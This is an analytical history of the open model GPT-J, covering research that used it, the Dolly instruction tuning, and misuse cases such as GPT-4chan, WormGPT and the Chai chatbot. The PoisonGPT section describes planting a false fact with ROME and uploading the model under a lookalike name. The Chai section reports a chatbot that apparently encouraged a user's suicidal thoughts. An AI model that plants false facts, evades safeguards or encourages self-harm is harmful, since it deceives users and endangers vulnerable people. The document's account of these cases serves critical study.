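It is also unclear how much a successful edit reveals about where the model keeps a fact. Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 6 shows that someone can control the answer from that layer, but not that the fact was there to begin with. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined this question in GPT-J and other models, and reported surprising differences between locating facts and editing them.

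Both of Meng's studies received money from an AI alignment grant by the foundation Open Philanthropy, so they are fair examples of the safety research that EleutherAI said would need open weights. They also bear on the sceptics' question of why GPT-2 was not enough. GPT-2 was enough for discovering ROME, since the main tracing experiments used it and GPT-J was used to confirm that the method worked on a model four times the size. GPT-J was the main test model for MEMIT. Both papers warn that the same techniques could plant false information in a model, as the PoisonGPT demonstration later did with ROME.

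### How GPT-J adds

Researchers were still finding uses for GPT-J in 2025. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how it adds two numbers below 100, which it did correctly 80.5% of the time. They looked at the vector GPT-J computes for a number a after its first layer, and found that a few quantities describe most of what matters for addition: a itself, plus

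cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives the position of a hand on a clock with T hours. The numbers 7 and 27 share a position on the ten-hour clock, so the hand's position there gives the last digit. Its position on the two-hour clock shows whether the number is odd or even. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and the paper uses that name for the whole arrangement.

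GPT-J's method for adding a and b resembles turning a clock hand from a forward by b hours. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer.

The evidence comes from an experiment much like causal tracing. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with their helix for the right number. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.2 points, while the real vector raised it by 8.3 and a polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by 3.1. They could not find the operation that combines the two helices, but they suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

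So GPT-J seems to have a fairly general procedure for addition, which fits the smaller frequency gap that Razeghi and colleagues found there. The helix explained less well how the model multiplies by 1.5. The helix study did need the weights, since the researchers had to read and replace vectors during the calculation.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that GPT-J represents numbers as helices and uses them to add. The paper focuses on GPT-J rather than Llama 3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, because GPT-J's simpler feed-forward layers make single neurons easier to interpret. But EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B, which scored 77.2%, has the same simple design and also represents numbers as helices.

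Pythia is the better choice for many other questions. GPT-J comes in only one size, so to study the effect of size, Carlini and colleagues had to compare it with the GPT-Neo models, which EleutherAI had trained with different software. They left out GPT-NeoX-20B because its training setup and tokens were too different. EleutherAI designed Pythia for such comparisons. It comes in a range of sizes, with versions trained on the Pile with and without duplicates, so researchers can vary one thing at a time.

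Researchers used GPT-J for longer in model editing, where MEMIT's published settings made it a convenient standard. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) still used it, with those settings, for a test of 10,000 edits. ROME, an editing method that had helped make GPT-J popular, stayed in use longer than GPT-J did. *CounterMoral* (2026) used it to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 and Llama 2.

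### Dolly

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the data and AI company Databricks turned GPT-J into a model that follows instructions. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which was named Dolly after the cloned sheep. In one example, both models were asked to write a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe. Dolly wrote one, while the original GPT-J produced a sort of panel discussion in which one speaker advised against writing love letters to dead people.

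Databricks used instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and answers. Its roughly 52,000 examples came from Alpaca, a Stanford project. According to Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b Model Card*, one pass through them took 30 minutes on one machine with eight graphics processors. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company told customers anybody could do this "for a hundred dollars". *Dolly Replication*, published by someone outside Databricks, describes a run that took six hours on a workstation with two processors.

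Conover and colleagues suggested that much of ChatGPT's apparent superiority might come from such examples rather than from a larger or better underlying model. Their evidence was a handful of sample answers, and the test results in the model card support a more modest conclusion. Dolly scored barely better than GPT-J on standard tests, and slightly worse on Winogrande. Databricks concluded that the tests miss something important, which is partly true, since they do not measure whether a model follows instructions. But the scores also suggest that Dolly knew little more than GPT-J did. Dolly classified the gene-editing technique CRISPR as a product, and it listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice when naming five science fiction books.

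Databricks argued for open weights as a way for companies to keep control. It said that companies should own their models because their most valuable data are often too sensitive to send to a provider. Databricks had a commercial interest in this argument, since it sold a platform for training models, but the argument was sound for companies that could not share their data with a provider. A business that only wanted good answers would have done better with ChatGPT.

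Companies could not use Dolly commercially. GPT-J's licence allowed it, but Stanford had used one of OpenAI's closed models to generate the Alpaca examples Dolly was trained on, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models. Alpaca's own licence was non-commercial, as Databricks noted in the documentation.

Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE that the first thing people asked was whether they could use Dolly commercially. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Hello Dolly*, regretted the choice of data but expected someone to make a free replacement soon. Databricks did so itself within three weeks, releasing 15,000 human-written examples for anyone to use. It trained Dolly 2.0 on them, and according to VentureBeat it used a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the base instead of GPT-J, which is half the size.

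## GPT-4chan and other misuse

Nine months before Databricks trained GPT-J to follow instructions, Yannic Kilcher trained it to imitate posts on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/. Kilcher is a machine-learning researcher whose YouTube channel explains AI papers. Almost everyone on 4chan posts anonymously, and /pol/ has very little moderation and is notorious for racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories.

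Kilcher used a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues had published in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) so that researchers could study hate speech and 4chan's influence on other sites. It contains nearly everything posted on /pol/ between 29 June 2016 and 1 November 2019, a total of 3,397,911 threads and 134,529,233 posts. Press reports differ on its size mostly because some count threads and others count posts. According to ykilcher's model card, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on the dataset for one epoch (a single pass through the data), following GPT-J's own fine-tuning guide.

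### Thirty thousand posts

Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ as if it were a person. According to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*, the first bot ran for 48 hours under the flag of the Seychelles. Nine more ran alongside it for the last 24 hours, and together they posted more than 15,000 times. Kilcher switched them off, made some changes and ran them for another day. In total, the bots made over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

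Kilcher put the 15,000 posts at more than 10% of the board's traffic that day, which is plausible. The share would be 13% based on the average of 112,300 posts a day that Papasavva and colleagues counted during their study period, or 10% based on The Next Web's figure of 150,000. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* puts the bots' output at 1,500 posts in a day, which is probably missing a zero.

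Users soon noticed that something was wrong, though some suspected government agents. Blank replies gave the bots away, because people on /pol/ often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave the text empty but could not add a picture. Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that users kept accusing each other of being bots even after the bots had gone.

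Kilcher revealed all this in a video on 3 June 2022. He published the weights on Hugging Face, along with code for running the model on a server, but kept the code for the bots private.

### How Hugging Face responded

A Hugging Face staff member later said that Kilcher had contacted the company about the model before releasing it, but that the company's feature for restricting access to a model was not ready. Andrey Kurenkov records this in his essay *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (The Gradient, 2022).

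At first Hugging Face kept the model available for download but switched off the demo on its page. On 7 June, after several days of criticism, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced that the company had rushed out the access feature and applied it to GPT-4chan. Hugging Face then blocked downloads, which Delangue confirmed to Vice for *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). The page stayed up with a notice about misuse. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and several had posted copies elsewhere, so the block mainly ended Hugging Face's own distribution of it.

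Delangue explained the first decision in KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that Hugging Face would have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But the company thought it useful to see how a model trained on such text compared with others, and hoped that it would draw attention to the risks. The model might also help researchers examine a part of the web that sometimes ends up in pretraining data. These are good reasons for giving researchers access, but they are weaker when applied to everybody, and several people in the discussion asked Hugging Face to take the weights down until it could distinguish researchers from other users.

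### Training, posting and publishing

Few of the critics objected to training the model. Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who opened the discussion, could understand why someone would train and test it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, saw nothing wrong with making a 4chan model and seeing how it behaved.

Oakden-Rayner called using the model to post on 4chan an experiment on people who had not consented, many of them probably teenagers, and said no ethics board would have approved it. Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber and not an academic, that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling", and that his bots were among the mildest things on 4chan. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had reinforced the board's views and might have pushed somebody over the edge.

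Nobody seems to have measured the effect on users, so the argument about harm is unsettled. Kilcher was probably right that 15,000 more abusive posts made little difference to a board that already had 100,000 a day. The objection about consent doesn't depend on harm, because the users were deceived either way.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement, *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan*. It had 360 signatures by 5 July, according to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022). Liang accepted that there could be scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but saw none for what Kilcher had done with this one. Dustin Tran, a Google researcher, publicly objected to the statement. Vee doubted that there was an "AI community" it could represent, because a few hundred researchers at universities and companies were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of people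 who worked with free models at home, without ethics board oversight.

Oakden-Rayner wanted AI researchers to control access to model weights the way medicine controls access to sensitive data, by requiring people to register, describe their project and sign an agreement. In reply, Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He also said that the model was too erratic for a targeted campaign. Kurenkov answered that a ready-made model saves a would-be harasser a lot of work, and that a lack of documented harm within days of the release proved nothing. But he conceded that the 4chan dataset was public, so someone with the skills could have built the same model quietly.

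### What GPT-J added

Kilcher's challenge concerned marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed marginal risk as the test for open models. Under this test, an analyst first names a specific threat and establishes how serious it already is and how well current defences handle it, then assesses what the open model adds and how hard that addition is to defend against. Most of the misuse studies the paper reviewed had skipped some of these steps.

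Kilcher was asking what GPT-4chan added to GPT-J, but judging EleutherAI's decision to release GPT-J requires asking what it added to earlier models. Cramer pointed out that Kilcher could not have used GPT-3, because OpenAI would have banned him for trying. That is a fair point against open weights in general, but GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were already free to download. Posts on /pol/ are short and often barely coherent, so either model might have imitated them passably. GPT-J probably made the bots more convincing, but Kilcher could have built bots without it.

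4chan eventually blocked Kilcher, and most large sites make this kind of automatic posting harder by requiring an account.

Later imitators have used models other than GPT-J. *GPT4chan Series Release* announced two models based on Llama 3.1 and Mistral and trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a remake of GPT-4chan, uses the Chinese model Qwen 2.5. frzr-labs gives access only to researchers it has vetted, much as Oakden-Rayner had suggested.

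### Was GPT-4chan more truthful?

Kilcher claimed that training on 4chan had made GPT-J more truthful. He based this on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4chan picked the true answer 22.5% of the time and GPT-J 20.2%, a difference of 19 questions.

But random guessing would score 22.6%. GPT-J does worse than chance because it has learned common misconceptions from its training text, and the test includes them as wrong answers. The larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on TruthfulQA than the smaller ones for the same reason. In Kurenkov's explanation, fine-tuning made the model forget some of the misconceptions and answer more randomly. If so, training it on meaningless strings might have raised its score even more.

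GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. The test counts such an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. Vee still thought Kilcher had made a legitimate point about a poor benchmark. Kilcher could have made that point without releasing the weights.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) offers a more recent comparison, though without 4chan data. Researchers fine-tuned models on posts from Reddit and from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Truthfulness fell in both cases, and fell further with heavier training. The researchers concluded that social media text generally has this effect.

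Two studies from 2025 found more constructive uses for Kilcher's dataset. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text mixed with different amounts of 4chan data. They then tried to make the models less toxic by "steering", which shifts some of a model's internal vectors away from the direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

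| Pretraining text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic but much easier to clean up. Li and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Weak steering barely reduced general prediction quality, while strong steering reduced it considerably in the 4chan model. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank above that. The result supports the critics who saw nothing wrong with training on the data, but it does not vindicate GPT-4chan, which Kilcher released with no such clean-up.

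*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini to rewrite 100,000 pairs of /pol/ messages, aiming to remove the abuse and keep the facts. Average toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale, slightly below that of conversations Gemini wrote from scratch. A small model fine-tuned on the cleaned text correctly answered 92% of questions about facts from the original posts. It also sounded more human, which would be as useful to spammers as to anyone else. Gemini failed to recognise the small model's replies as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4% before the fine-tuning.

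### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the French security company Mithril Security used GPT-J to show how someone might spread a doctored model. Its staff edited the weights with ROME, the method for changing single facts, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face as *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B*, leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face has since disabled that copy for breaking its rules.

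Mithril argued that users had no way to tell where a model came from and that standard tests would not catch the change. Its evidence was that the edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on ToxiGen. But ToxiGen tests for hate speech, so there was no reason to expect it to detect a false statement about the Moon landing. Meng and colleagues' own tests had also shown that such edits can have side effects. Mithril was also promoting its own tool for certifying where a model came from.

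Criminals have long used lookalike names with ordinary software, and a user could defeat the trick by checking the publisher. GPT-J had a trusted name to imitate and a well-tested editing method, though ROME also worked on GPT-2. The demonstration did identify a real weakness of open distribution, since nobody can pass off a doctored copy of a model that is available only through its maker's interface. However, users of a closed model cannot check what its maker has changed.

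### WormGPT

The same month, the email security company SlashNext reported that someone on a criminal forum was selling access to WormGPT, a chatbot with no restrictions. SlashNext said WormGPT was built on GPT-J. The seller claimed to have trained it on data about malware but did not specify which.

There is little evidence that WormGPT was useful. SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive and cunning. But SlashNext sells protection against such emails, and it judged only one, without comparing it to what a person or ChatGPT would have written. When researchers at the security company Sophos read criminal forums later in 2023, they found a lot of scepticism about tools of this kind, and some users suspected scams.

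WormGPT's developer shut it down in August 2023, blaming the publicity, after the journalist Brian Krebs revealed who was behind it. Others kept using the name. In 2025 Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold as WormGPT and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open model, and the other on xAI's commercial model Grok, with instructions that bypassed Grok's safeguards.

By July 2023, a closed model could serve the purpose too, since ChatGPT would write a polite request for payment for anyone who did not mention the fraud. GPT-J was then two years old, and Meta's stronger LLaMA weights had leaked. GPT-J gave the seller a model that no provider could switch off, but several others would have done the same. Criminals now have far better open models to choose from.

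### The Chai chatbot

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the Chai app. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow believed that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and messages she showed the newspaper appeared to encourage his suicidal thoughts. Her account and the messages cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

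Chai's connection to GPT-J is better documented than WormGPT's. Chloe Xiang reported in Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that Chai's model was originally based on GPT-J and that the company had fine-tuned it repeatedly, partly on users' feedback. Thomas Rianlan, one of Chai's founders, told Xiang that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had made the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. Chai added a warning for users who mentioned suicide, but Xiang could still get harmful answers by asking for them directly.

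By Rianlan's account, most of the responsibility lies with Chai. EleutherAI had warned in the model card that GPT-J was not fit for conversations with people as it stood, and Chai's changes seem to have made the chatbot more absorbing without making it safe. Chai could also have built its app on another open model. The clearest difference GPT-J made was that no supplier, including EleutherAI, could cut off Chai's access to the model. OpenAI had done this in 2021 to Project December, a service for creating chatbots that imitated particular people, after its developer refused to add filters and monitoring.
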